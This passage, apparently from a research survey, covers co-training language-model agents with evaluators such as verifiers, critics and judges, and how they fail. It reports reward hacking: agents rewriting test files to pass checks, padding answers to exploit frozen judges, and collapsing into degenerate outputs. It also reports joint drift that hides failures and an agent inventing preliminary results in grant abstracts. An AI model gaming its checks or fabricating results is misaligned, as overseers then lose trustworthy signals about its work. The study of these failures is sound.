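These findings suggest that updating an evaluator should help, but few studies have tested this using a frozen evaluator that starts out as good as the updated one and the same total compute for both runs. Without these controls, any gain could come from a better initial evaluator or from more training compute.

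*RL Tango* (2025) describes a system that trains an agent and a separate verifier on mathematics problems with known answers. The answer key shows whether a final answer is right, so the verifier judges the individual steps.

The agent writes a solution in marked steps, and a program compares the final answer with the key. The verifier reads the solution without seeing the key, then gives a verdict on each step and on the whole solution. If there are K steps, an approved step earns the agent 1/K and a rejected one costs it 1/K, which removes the advantage of splitting a solution into more steps. The agent's update uses

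(1 − α) × advantage from the key + α × advantage from the step verdicts.

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.001, which limits how far the agent can exploit the verifier late in training.

The verifier is updated once after every three agent updates. It earns one point if its overall verdict matches the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. The individual steps aren't labeled, so the verifier learns to judge them only because doing so helps it reach the right overall verdict.

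Most solutions were wrong at first, so in early experiments the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. The researchers fixed this by weighting each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions in its group, correct or wrong. If 10 of 100 solutions are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

The agent started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier from Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. After 200 agent steps, the agent averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for an agent trained with the answer key alone. On MATH-500, it matched the other agent's 200-step accuracy after 60 steps. Those 60 steps exclude the verifier's 40-step warm-up and later updates, so the comparison is not at equal compute.

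The test with a frozen verifier used 1.5-billion-parameter models and a much simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words. The agent trained with the frozen verifier made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up less accurate than an agent trained without a verifier. The co-trained pair did best. Because the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, this result shows that inaccurate feedback does harm, but it doesn't show that accurate feedback becomes less useful as the agent learns.

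### Learning from the agent's improvement

A piece of advice has no answer key, but one can check whether it helps. This is the idea behind ECHO, the training method that Li and colleagues propose. The agent attempts a task and the environment's own scoring program gives the attempt a score s₀ between 0 and 1. A critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight critiques. The agent tries again with each critique, and the program scores every new attempt. If a new attempt scores s₁, the critic's reward is

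ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁)).

The logarithm gives more credit for the same improvement when the attempt is already good. The credit is about 0.05 for a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 and about 0.29 for a rise from 0.90 to 0.95. The critic and the agent both update at every step.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a frozen critic and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the final scores with Qwen3-4B as the agent.

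| | Shopping | Household tasks | Science experiments | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Updated critic | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

The frozen critic made the agent much worse at science experiments, perhaps because the agent followed advice that missed the real problem. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, a frozen critic again hurt performance on the science tasks but helped slightly on the other three.

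This comparison is one of the more direct tests of updating an evaluator. Both runs used the same procedure for critiques and new attempts, though the frozen run avoided the computation needed to update the critic. The comparison doesn't fully establish whether the frozen critic became outdated or had never learned the task. The training curves for shopping suggest that it became outdated, since the run with the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later. A cleaner test would train the critic for a while before freezing it.

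ECHO's tie to ground truth is the scoring program. If that program is biased, the critic learns to recommend whatever it overrates.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, do without such a program. They alternate between two steps. First, they update the agent using the current reward model. Then they keep the agent fixed and train the reward model on answers the agent wrote before and after the update. They assume the later answers are better, so nobody has to label them. EvoLM made the same assumption for its rubric writer.

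If an update improves 70% of the answers and makes 30% worse, 30% of the new labels are wrong. These mistakes are unlikely to be random, because when the reward model overrates a feature, the agent produces more of it, and the feature is counted as an improvement in the next round of labels. The only outside information is what the reward model learned before the process began.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent won 54.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for answer length, and the reward model matched GPT-4o on RewardBench. These scores alone don't show how much updating the reward model improved the agent.

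### One model in both roles

Tango, ECHO and Mutual-Taught use separate models for the agent and the evaluator. Using one set of parameters for both roles saves memory, and practice in judging may make the model better at solving tasks. It also means that the evaluator changes whenever the agent does. But the two are then likely to share mistakes, and shared mistakes made a judge rank better agents lower.

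Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems in this way. For each problem, the model writes several programs, and unit tests determine which are correct. The model then reads pairs of these programs and scores both. If v is its score for a program, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, it earns

½ × (1 − |v − y|)

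for each program, but only if v is within 0.2 of y. A model that gives 0.9 to a correct program and 0.3 to a wrong one earns 0.45 for the first and nothing for the second. This threshold, along with a restriction on which pairs to use, keeps the two roles from collapsing together.

The main comparison limited each problem to eight generated texts. The ordinary agent used all eight for programs, while the co-trained model used four for programs and four for judging. Although the co-trained model had half as many programs to learn from, its first-attempt success rate was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher across three benchmarks.

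The ordinary agent had no evaluator other than the tests, so this comparison doesn't show whether updating an evaluator helps. In a second comparison, which comes closer to showing this, the researchers trained another model to judge programs that the untrained model had written in advance. When both models chose among their own programs, the one trained to judge its current programs did better on all three benchmarks. This supports training on current outputs, but the comparison didn't include a frozen evaluator.

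*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) similarly reuses answers that a program has already checked against a key, turning them into exercises in which the model decides whether an answer is correct, picks the better of two, or repairs a wrong one. This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model that reads both text and images from 49.1% to 58.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks. But training on the answer key alone raised the average to 55.2%, or 56.6% when the model trained that way could also check and revise its own answers at test time.

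Liu and colleagues describe SPARK as a loop in which better judging produces better rewards. But during training, the rewards for solving problems come from the answer key, so better judging can improve problem solving only through the parameters the two tasks share. They did not compare SPARK with a frozen evaluator at equal compute. They estimate that training with a separate reward model has about twice the GPU cost of SPARK.

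*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model partly on rewards from its own judgments. It mixes three kinds of training data. For mathematics and programming problems, the reward comes from known answers or tests. For sets of answers that people or other models have already ranked, the model scores the answers, and its reward is the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Four answers make six pairs, so ordering five correctly and one wrongly gives a reward of 0.67. For open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers, scores them itself and learns from those scores. Training includes these requests only after 100 steps, when the model has had some practice as a judge.

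The researchers compared URPO with training against a frozen reward model that also scored several answers at once. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO reached 44.8 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 in mathematics, compared with 42.2 and 32.7 with the frozen reward model. The untrained model scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods' mathematics averages were almost identical. URPO's agent also trained directly on the ranked answers, which the other agent didn't, so the gains may come partly from the extra data. The researchers also did not match total compute.

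Lu and colleagues also report that URPO produced a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.2 on RewardBench against 83.6. The version that scored 85.2 was trained without open-ended requests and never used its own judgments as rewards. Its score is evidence that practice in reasoning helps a judge, but not much evidence about the effect of learning from self-assigned scores. When the researchers left out the ranked answers instead, the RewardBench score was only 62.4, so outside preferences were essential.

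### Updating at set intervals

Frequent updates keep an evaluator close to the agent's current outputs, but they change what a score means. An agent that scores 0.8 today may be no better than one that scored 0.7 yesterday. Developers can instead freeze the evaluator for a period and replace it only after a test.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) improves the evaluator during a search for better agents. The search edits the agents' code, including their instructions and tools, but not the parameters of the underlying language models. During each period, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents while the search develops possible replacements for it. At the end of the period, the system tests the current evaluator and the candidates on a held-out set of trusted labels, and replaces the evaluator only if a candidate scores higher. After a replacement, the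 system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that scores from different evaluators never mix.

The test limits how much accuracy a bad replacement can lose. If each measured accuracy is within η of the true value, the new evaluator's true accuracy on the labeled data can be at most 2η below the old one's, so an error of two percentage points allows a drop of at most four. Scoring agents again adds work, but making each period longer than the last keeps the extra work manageable. If each period ends after twice as many evaluations as the last, rescoring everything at each change at most doubles the total number of evaluations.

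In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers, and the trusted labels were acceptance decisions on existing papers. One search changed its reviewer as it ran, and a similar search kept its reviewer frozen. The two searches used about the same amount of compute. Four automated reviewers accepted, on average, 38.8% of papers from the agent with the changing reviewer and 21.8% from the other agent. One of the four came from the changing-reviewer search, but without it the averages are still 42.0% and 25.7%. Of these designs, this one comes closest to a comparison with a frozen evaluator at equal compute. No human reviewed the papers, so it is uncertain whether those from the changing-reviewer search were better or only more persuasive to automated reviewers.

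In proof writing, the two searches did equally well at what the researchers treat as the same cost. A longer search with the changing grader raised the average score from 3.73 to 4.33 out of 7, but the standard errors were about 0.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, the agent with an evolving code reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline. Both searches used the benchmark's tests, but the baseline had no reviewer. The result therefore shows the value of adding a reviewer but can't show whether the reviewer needed to evolve.

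The trusted labels come from a fixed dataset, so a reviewer could score well on them and still misjudge the current agent's papers. Iacob and colleagues partly address this by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting generated papers that the previous reviewer had accepted.

*EvoRS* (2026) applies interval updates to reinforcement learning. After every N updates of the agent, it examines the agent's recent answers and the scores the reward system gave them, then decides whether to change that system. A separate program proposes the changes but does not score answers.

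### A trained verifier against the agent's own feedback

An evaluator that starts out good enough might not need frequent updates. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a verifier first, then freeze it while the agent learns.

A model can often find the flaw in a solution when it has a correct one for comparison, and the method relies on this. One copy of Qwen3-8B receives the reference solution and acts as the teacher. A second copy receives only the problem and the agent's attempt, and learns to assign the same probabilities to possible feedback as the teacher. The second copy also receives a reward when its verdict matches the known answer. After training, it gives feedback without a reference solution.

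Training a verifier can make up for its smaller size. On problems that the base Qwen3-8B solved occasionally, but less than 20% of the time, that model reached 20.6% accuracy with an untrained 8-billion-parameter verifier and 21.7% with a trained verifier of only 1.7 billion parameters. It reached 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4% with a trained 8-billion-parameter one.

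The researchers then used the verifier to train an agent that had stopped improving with an answer key alone. The agent wrote a solution, received feedback from the verifier and revised it, and its reward depended on whether the final answer matched the key. In a second version, the agent gave itself feedback. The table shows accuracy on new problems without feedback and after 20 rounds of feedback and revision at test time.

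| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Answer key and the agent's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Answer key and the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

On the first attempt, the agent's practice with its own feedback accounted for 6.1 points of the 7.5-point gain, and the trained verifier added the other 1.4. After 20 rounds, the verifier added 3.9 points, partly because it also gave the feedback during the test. Further training with the answer key alone for the same number of steps brought no gain, although each of those steps involved less generated text than a step with feedback and revision.

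When the agent gave itself feedback, the evaluator changed with every update because both roles used the same parameters. A frozen verifier with better training still produced the better agent. Wu and Raghunathan trained the agent for only one round and did not test a trained verifier that kept learning, so this doesn't show that freezing is better in general. They suggest alternating between training the agent and the verifier, using the improved agent's harder-to-detect mistakes to train the next verifier.

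## Training a judge to tell reference answers from the agent's

Most of these co-training methods need an answer key, unit tests or existing preferences to label the agent's outputs. For many tasks, such as writing a grant proposal, developers have plenty of good reference answers but no reliable way to score a new attempt. They do know which answers are references and which came from the agent, so adversarial co-training trains a judge to tell the two apart. The agent is rewarded when the judge mistakes its answer for a reference answer.

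The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network generates samples, such as images, while a second, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample is real. If an output has probability r in the real data and probability a in the generator's output, the best possible estimate is

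D = r / (r + a).

When the generator matches the data exactly, the discriminator D assigns 1/2 to every output. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) used a discriminator to train agents from an expert's behavior, without any other reward. On most of the harder simulated movement tasks, the agents almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

### How Reinforced Adversarial Learning works

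Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, apply this idea to language models that reason before they answer. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), trains a separate agent and judge in four steps:

1. The agent receives a task, writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing, and the judge never sees it.
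2. The judge reads the task and one answer, without the agent's reasoning. It chooses between the letters A, for a reference, and B, for an answer from the agent. D is the probability it assigns to A.
3. The agent's reward is D, and it trains on this reward with GRPO and a KL penalty.
4. The judge trains on references and on the agent's answers. Its loss is −ln D for a reference and −ln(1 − D) for an answer from the agent, so confident mistakes cost it the most.

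A gate pauses the judge's training when the judge becomes too accurate at telling reference answers from the agent's. The program keeps a running average of the judge's accuracy on each batch, measured before the judge trains on it. After a warm-up period, the program skips the judge's update whenever this average exceeds 0.90 for multiplication or 0.75 for the other tasks. It skips at most 20 updates in a row for multiplication and 50 for the other tasks, so that the judge keeps up with the agent's current answers.

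### From surface cues to correctness

The judge's labels record who wrote an answer, so even a correct answer from the agent gets the label B. On a task with only one right answer, this does no harm if the judge is good enough. Suppose the references are always right and the agent solves a problem with probability p. An ideal judge then scores the correct answer 1/(1 + p) and every wrong answer 0, by the formula for D. The score for a correct answer falls from 0.83 when p is 0.2 to 0.53 when p is 0.9, but GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so the agent gets the same advantages as it would from an answer key.

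A judge can start with much cruder distinctions. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits. Suppose the agent gets the number of digits right half the time, and the judge has learned to check only that. The judge gives answers of the right length a score of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and all others 0, so the agent learns to get the length right. Once the agent always does, length no longer separates its answers from the references, and the judge can reduce its loss only by finding another difference, such as a wrong last digit or, eventually, a wrong product.

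Bou and colleagues call this process a curriculum, though their evidence for it is indirect. In multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the agent improved, but it still gave higher scores to answers closer to the correct product. This link between score and closeness was stronger for larger judges, particularly late in training.

### How large the judge has to be

Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks that a program can check, but used the program only for evaluation. The first task was four-digit multiplication. The second, Countdown-Code, was to edit a Python file to combine three or four numbers into a target value, using each number once. The third was to work out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure. For each task, they kept the agent fixed and varied the size of the judge, using only models from the Qwen3 family.

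| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
| RL with the checking program | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the agent | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |

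The figures are accuracies, except for Countdown-Code, where they are average rewards that include 0.2 for a readable but wrong solution.

On Countdown-Code, the judge had to be much larger than the agent. Smaller judges stopped helping or made the agent worse, and a 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the checking program. A 32-billion-parameter judge, about 19 times the agent's size, outperformed the program after 4,000 steps. In multiplication, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, about three times the agent's size, was enough to match the program by 3,000 steps. In chemistry, a judge the same size as the agent outperformed the program.

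On the first two tasks, RAL's lead is within the margin of error, and RAL also trained for longer than the agents it was compared with. The judge in Countdown-Code also had help from its instructions, which listed the rules for a valid solution and included whether the agent had changed the test file. These results therefore show that a large judge can match a checking program, but not that it is better.

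The lead in chemistry is too large to be due to chance. It may be because the agent learns nothing from a yes-or-no reward when all the answers in a group are wrong, whereas the judge can still score some wrong answers above others. But fine-tuning on the references worked far better than either kind of reinforcement learning, so this task gives little reason to use RAL.

### Writing abstracts

RAL is meant for tasks that have no program to check the answers. In one experiment, Bou and colleagues asked an agent to write a plausible research abstract without naming a field. All the reference abstracts came from medicine and biomedicine. With a judge that kept learning, the agent came to write almost only biomedical abstracts, on varied topics. They also trained an agent with a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given the intended field and compared each abstract with a real one. The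 reward kept rising, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Haiku had never been trained on the references, so freezing may not be the only reason for this failure.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a judge that learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the small model's. In one run, they trained the judge on the small model's answers for two epochs and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the small model was exploiting the judge by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the judge kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps. This is direct evidence that updating the judge throughout training can prevent reward hacking when training it only beforehand does not.

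Bou and colleagues' hardest task was to write an abstract for a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, given only its title. The agent had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. Evaluators then saw a real abstract beside a generated one and tried to pick out the generated one. People who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD were wrong 55% of the time for the trained agent, so they could not tell its abstracts from real ones. They were wrong 44% of the time for the untrained agent and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. Five language-model judges were wrong 35% of the time for the trained agent and at most 4% for the other models, so they could evidently still detect differences that the human experts missed.

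### One model in both roles

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a single model as both agent and critic in a method called RARO. The critic reads an expert's answer and the agent's answer to the same question, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a point if it picks correctly, and the agent earns a point if the critic picks wrongly. A tie earns each of them part of a point. In one setting, a tie was worth 0.55 to the critic, so it did best to declare one unless it was more than 55% sure of its pick.

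In an earlier design, the critic judged single answers and the agent received a reward of either 1 or 0. As the agent's answers came to resemble the expert's, the critic could no longer tell them apart, so the reward became nearly random. RAL reduces this randomness by using the judge's probability as the reward, so when the judge can't distinguish the answers, each one gets about 0.5.

RARO did better than fine-tuning on the expert answers but worse than training with a checking program. On problems from the DeepMath dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with the program. On a simpler arithmetic puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 54.4% with RARO and 57.7% with the program, a difference that could be due to chance. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote poems, GPT-5 preferred them to the experts' poems 25% of the time.

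Sharing one model probably did not hold RARO back, because using separate models gave slightly worse results on DeepMath. A larger critic might help, as larger judges did in RAL, but the two studies used different models and tasks. In early runs, the agent cycled through a fixed set of strategies that fooled the critic. To keep the critic able to detect old strategies, Cai and colleagues drew half of its training pairs from past answers. Without these pairs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

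### When the judge is too weak or too strong

A weak judge rewards the differences it can detect, which may not be the important ones. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a program-repair agent using only a judge that compared its repairs with human ones. The agent learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not fix more bugs. In a story-writing experiment that combined two rewards, a judge that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the agent's stories varied widely during training. Giving the judge short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable.

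A judge that is too strong can give the agent no signal for improving. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that when real and generated samples barely overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly while its gradient is zero at almost every sample. The generator learns from that gradient, so its updates shrink towards zero.

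Language-model agents learn from the judge's scores instead, but a similar problem arises when all the scores are close to zero. GRPO then magnifies tiny differences between the scores, and these may be noise.

A judge can be large without being too far ahead of the agent. A large judge can learn subtler differences, and RAL's gate is meant to keep it from learning them much faster than the agent can respond. But the gate is a rough tool because it relies only on accuracy, and high accuracy can be harmless. If the agent solves 10% of problems, an ideal judge correctly classifies 95% of an equal mix of reference answers and the agent's, yet it still scores correct answers far above wrong ones. The gate would pause this judge as readily as one that gave all the agent's answers nearly the same score.

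Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the small model on GPT-5-Chat's answers, so the two models' answers differed less at the start. Without this step, the judge could easily tell the answers apart early in training, and the final model was worse.

### The limit of learning by resemblance

With an ideal judge, the agent's average reward is highest, at 0.5, when it reproduces the references' mix of answers exactly, including their mistakes. Suppose the references answer a question correctly 90% of the time and make the same mistake the other 10%. An agent that is always right gets an average reward of 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, which is less than 0.5. If it then made the references' mistake once, an ideal judge would score that answer close to 1, because only the references had given it before. Training would therefore make the agent more likely to repeat the mistake.

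This did not matter in multiplication, where every reference was correct, but it matters more for grant abstracts. Real abstracts often describe preliminary findings, and the trained agent learned to do the same. Given only a title about kidney injury, it wrote that preliminary studies in mice had shown its treatment to work better than a drug in clinical development, though it had no results to report. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the agent and the judge real research results.

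The same limit applies to Self-Play Fine-Tuning, a related method in which a model learns to tell human answers from those of its previous version. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that a fixed set of human answers "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance. Developers can raise the ceiling by keeping only the best references, but going beyond it requires information about what would be better than those references. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) gets this information from demonstrations ranked from worse to better, which can reveal what improves performance.

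A checking program, where one exists, can supply the missing information. Damani and colleagues multiply its result by D, so an answer must both pass the check and resemble the references to score well. In program repair, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones.

Adding a judge to the check can also protect against faults in the check. In their version of Countdown-Code, the agent could pass by rewriting the test file, and 10% of the reference answers did this. Agents trained with the check alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty, while the agent that also had a judge cheated 1% of the time. That agent began to cheat around step 30 but soon stopped, probably because the judge had learned to associate cheating with the agent. For example, if 10% of reference answers and 90% of the agent's passing answers cheat, an ideal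 judge gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1 and an honest one 0.9.

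## How evaluator and agent can drift together

An evaluator and an agent can come to agree more while failures go undetected if the labels used to update the evaluator come mostly from the agent or from the evaluator itself. This joint drift can start when a model learns from its own verdicts, when both models get more reward by agreeing, or when both make the same mistakes.

In joint drift, the evaluator's own standard can change during training, which cannot happen when an agent hacks a frozen evaluator. Suppose a developer saves 100 wrong answers before training, and the evaluator rejects 80 of them. A frozen evaluator will still reject those 80 after training, so its false-positive rate can rise only because the agent now writes different wrong answers. In joint drift, the evaluator may also come to accept some of the 80. The developer can then repeat an early measurement only if someone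 kept a copy of the early evaluator.

Agreement between an evaluator and an agent also rises when the agent improves under a good evaluator, so a rise alone doesn't show that the two are drifting together. If the evaluator accepts 60% of the agent's answers at the start of training and 95% at the end, the agent's accuracy may have risen to 95% or fallen to 5%.

### Learning from a majority vote

A simple way to train an agent without an answer key is majority voting. The agent answers each question several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. The agent's own majority is then the evaluator, so the evaluator changes with every update to the agent. Voting is a reasonable start because a model's most common answer is usually right more often than a single attempt.

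Suppose an agent answers a question 16 times. Nine answers make the same mistake, five are correct, and two make other mistakes. The vote picks the shared mistake. Under GRPO, those nine answers get an advantage of +0.88 and the other seven, including all the correct ones, get −1.13. The vote accepts none of the correct answers and 9 of the 11 wrong ones, so its J is −0.82 and training makes the agent worse at this question.

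He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how this continues. If each round of training runs until the reward balances a KL penalty of strength β, measured from where the round began, it multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the example develops like this:

| Rounds of training | Answers that match the vote | Correct answers |
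|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 31% |
| 1 | 78% | 16% |
| 2 | 90% | 7% |
| 3 | 96% | 3% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% |

Each real update covers only part of this distance, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that the most common answer's share approaches 100% as long as that answer remains the most common and every update raises its share. The proof holds whether the answer is right or wrong.

The winning answer doesn't need a majority at first. On four problems that He and colleagues tracked, it began with 7% to 15% of 1,024 samples and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. Training changed the model's top answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training increased the model's confidence in its original top answer.

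### How long runs collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes, taken over 32 answers per question. At its best, the agent was about twice as accurate on held-out competition problems as before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched an agent trained on the real answers.

On the third set, which had about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the agent answered every question with the number 1 and incoherent text. This earns full reward because the reward measures agreement among the agent's answers, and they are all the same.

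Rewards can become less accurate well before such a collapse. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked the rewards from voting against the real answers while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of questions on which the vote was correct stayed at around 70%.

Rewards can be more accurate than votes because a wrong vote still rejects other wrong answers. Suppose three of 16 answers share the winning mistake, one is correct, and the other 12 are wrong in different ways. The vote correctly rejects those 12, so 75% of the rewards are right. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which only 37% of the votes were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Training on votes makes the answers more alike, so a wrong vote rejects fewer wrong answers. When nine answers share the mistake, as in the first example, only two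 of the 16 rewards are right.

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes two runs in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. In one, which they attribute to He and colleagues, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. In the other, the accuracy of the agent's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

A developer who watched only the training process would see higher rewards, more consistent answers and a more confident model, which also accompany real learning. The final collapse is easier to notice. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped as accuracy fell. Other rewards based on confidence fail in more visible ways. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, while rewarding low uncertainty at each word led to repetitive text.

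Even a test with real answers can miss some of the damage if it reports only an average. Gupta and Joshi describe three models that together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

### When voting still helps

Voting works best on a small set of problems. When He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Shafayat et al. suggest that an agent soon becomes unanimous on every problem in a small set. All its answers to a problem then earn the same score, so learning stops before the agent finds a strategy that works for every problem.

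Training on small sets was safe even when the votes were wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always a mistake. Training reinforced those mistakes, yet accuracy on two other mathematics tests rose. They attribute the gain to the model becoming more decisive in general, which helps on any problem where its preferred answer is already right. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model learned to solve the 32 problems.

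This makes voting suitable for adapting a model to a particular set of questions shortly before it answers them. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which such training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition test with 30 problems. They also warn that this model may already have been trained on problems from that test, which casts doubt on some of its reported gains.

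The starting model also affects how long the reward stays accurate. In He and colleagues' experiments, reward accuracy fell to almost zero within 200 steps for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 0.8 for a related model that had already trained on examples of reasoning. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on real answers.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

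Adjusting the training settings mostly changed when the collapse came. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers for five kinds of reward. Nearly every setting eventually made the agent worse, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

Shafayat and colleagues had more success with three other methods. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1% of the training set was enough, because accuracy peaked at about the same time on every test.

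Another approach was to have the untrained model vote once and keep those labels for the whole run. Training became much more stable, and the agent did about as well as it did with constantly updated labels.

The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without an answer key by how often the untrained model's answers to the same problem matched. The agent did not collapse in three passes through this set, and it became about as accurate as one trained on real answers to all the problems. But the reward soon settled near 0.9, which left little to learn from, so longer training could still have caused a collapse.

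A frozen evaluator differs from fixed labels, which accept one answer to each question and reject all others, because it must also score kinds of output it has never seen. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an agent learned to exploit a frozen confidence scorer after about 100 steps. A version of the scorer that changed with the agent kept working for all 150 steps, although the same type of reward collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

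Pan and colleagues instead added a co-trained verifier to the vote, using one model as both solver and verifier. After the vote, the model reads solutions that reached the winning answer, and the program drops the question unless the model approves more than half of them. To train the model as a verifier, the program labels the winning answer as correct and the least common answer as wrong.

With this addition, reward accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed above 90%, and the share of correctly labeled questions rose from 75% to 88%. Across three models, first-attempt accuracy on four tests averaged 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with voting alone. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging its own MATH-500 answers also rose, from 54.0% to 86.5%.

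Still, the verifier's labels come from the vote, so it can reject a wrong majority only if what it learned from questions the vote got right carries over to questions the vote gets wrong. If the model makes the same mistake on a whole class of problems, the vote and the verifier may both accept the wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods without outside information can delay collapse but cannot correct a consistently wrong consensus, whereas occasional outside checks recover most of the lost accuracy.

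Self-checking is more promising when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. had models judge their own solutions to Countdown number puzzles. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the agent began to exploit the checker, but then recovered while real accuracy kept rising. Success depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

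### When both roles earn more from bad work

The evaluator and agent can also drift together when the labels are correct, if the rewards favor the wrong behavior. In *V1*, Singh and colleagues trained one model to write programs and to score pairs of them, with unit tests as the ground truth. If both programs in a pair are wrong, the model earns the full verification reward by scoring both near zero, which is easiest when the programs are empty.

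An empty program earns the agent no reward, but neither does any other wrong program, so the agent loses nothing by giving up on a problem it can't solve. Giving up also makes verification trivial. Since the agent and the verifier share the same parameters, the model can drift towards writing empty programs and correctly judging them to be wrong. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program, so a model that writes only empty programs earns no verification reward.

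They also had to stop the verifier from giving every program a middling score, so they gave it points only when its score was within 0.2 of the truth. Without this rule, a score of 0.5 would earn 0.25 points for any program. A verifier that couldn't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones would average the same by guessing 0 or 1 on an even mix of the two, so the points would not favor guessing over a constant 0.5. Under the rule, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while guessing 0 or 1 still earns 0.25 on average.

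During a collapse into empty programs, the verifier's accuracy would approach 100% while the share of programs that pass the unit tests fell. A developer who tracked both numbers would easily spot the problem. It would be much harder to spot if the verifier's verdicts were the only measure of the programs.

### When accepting everything pays

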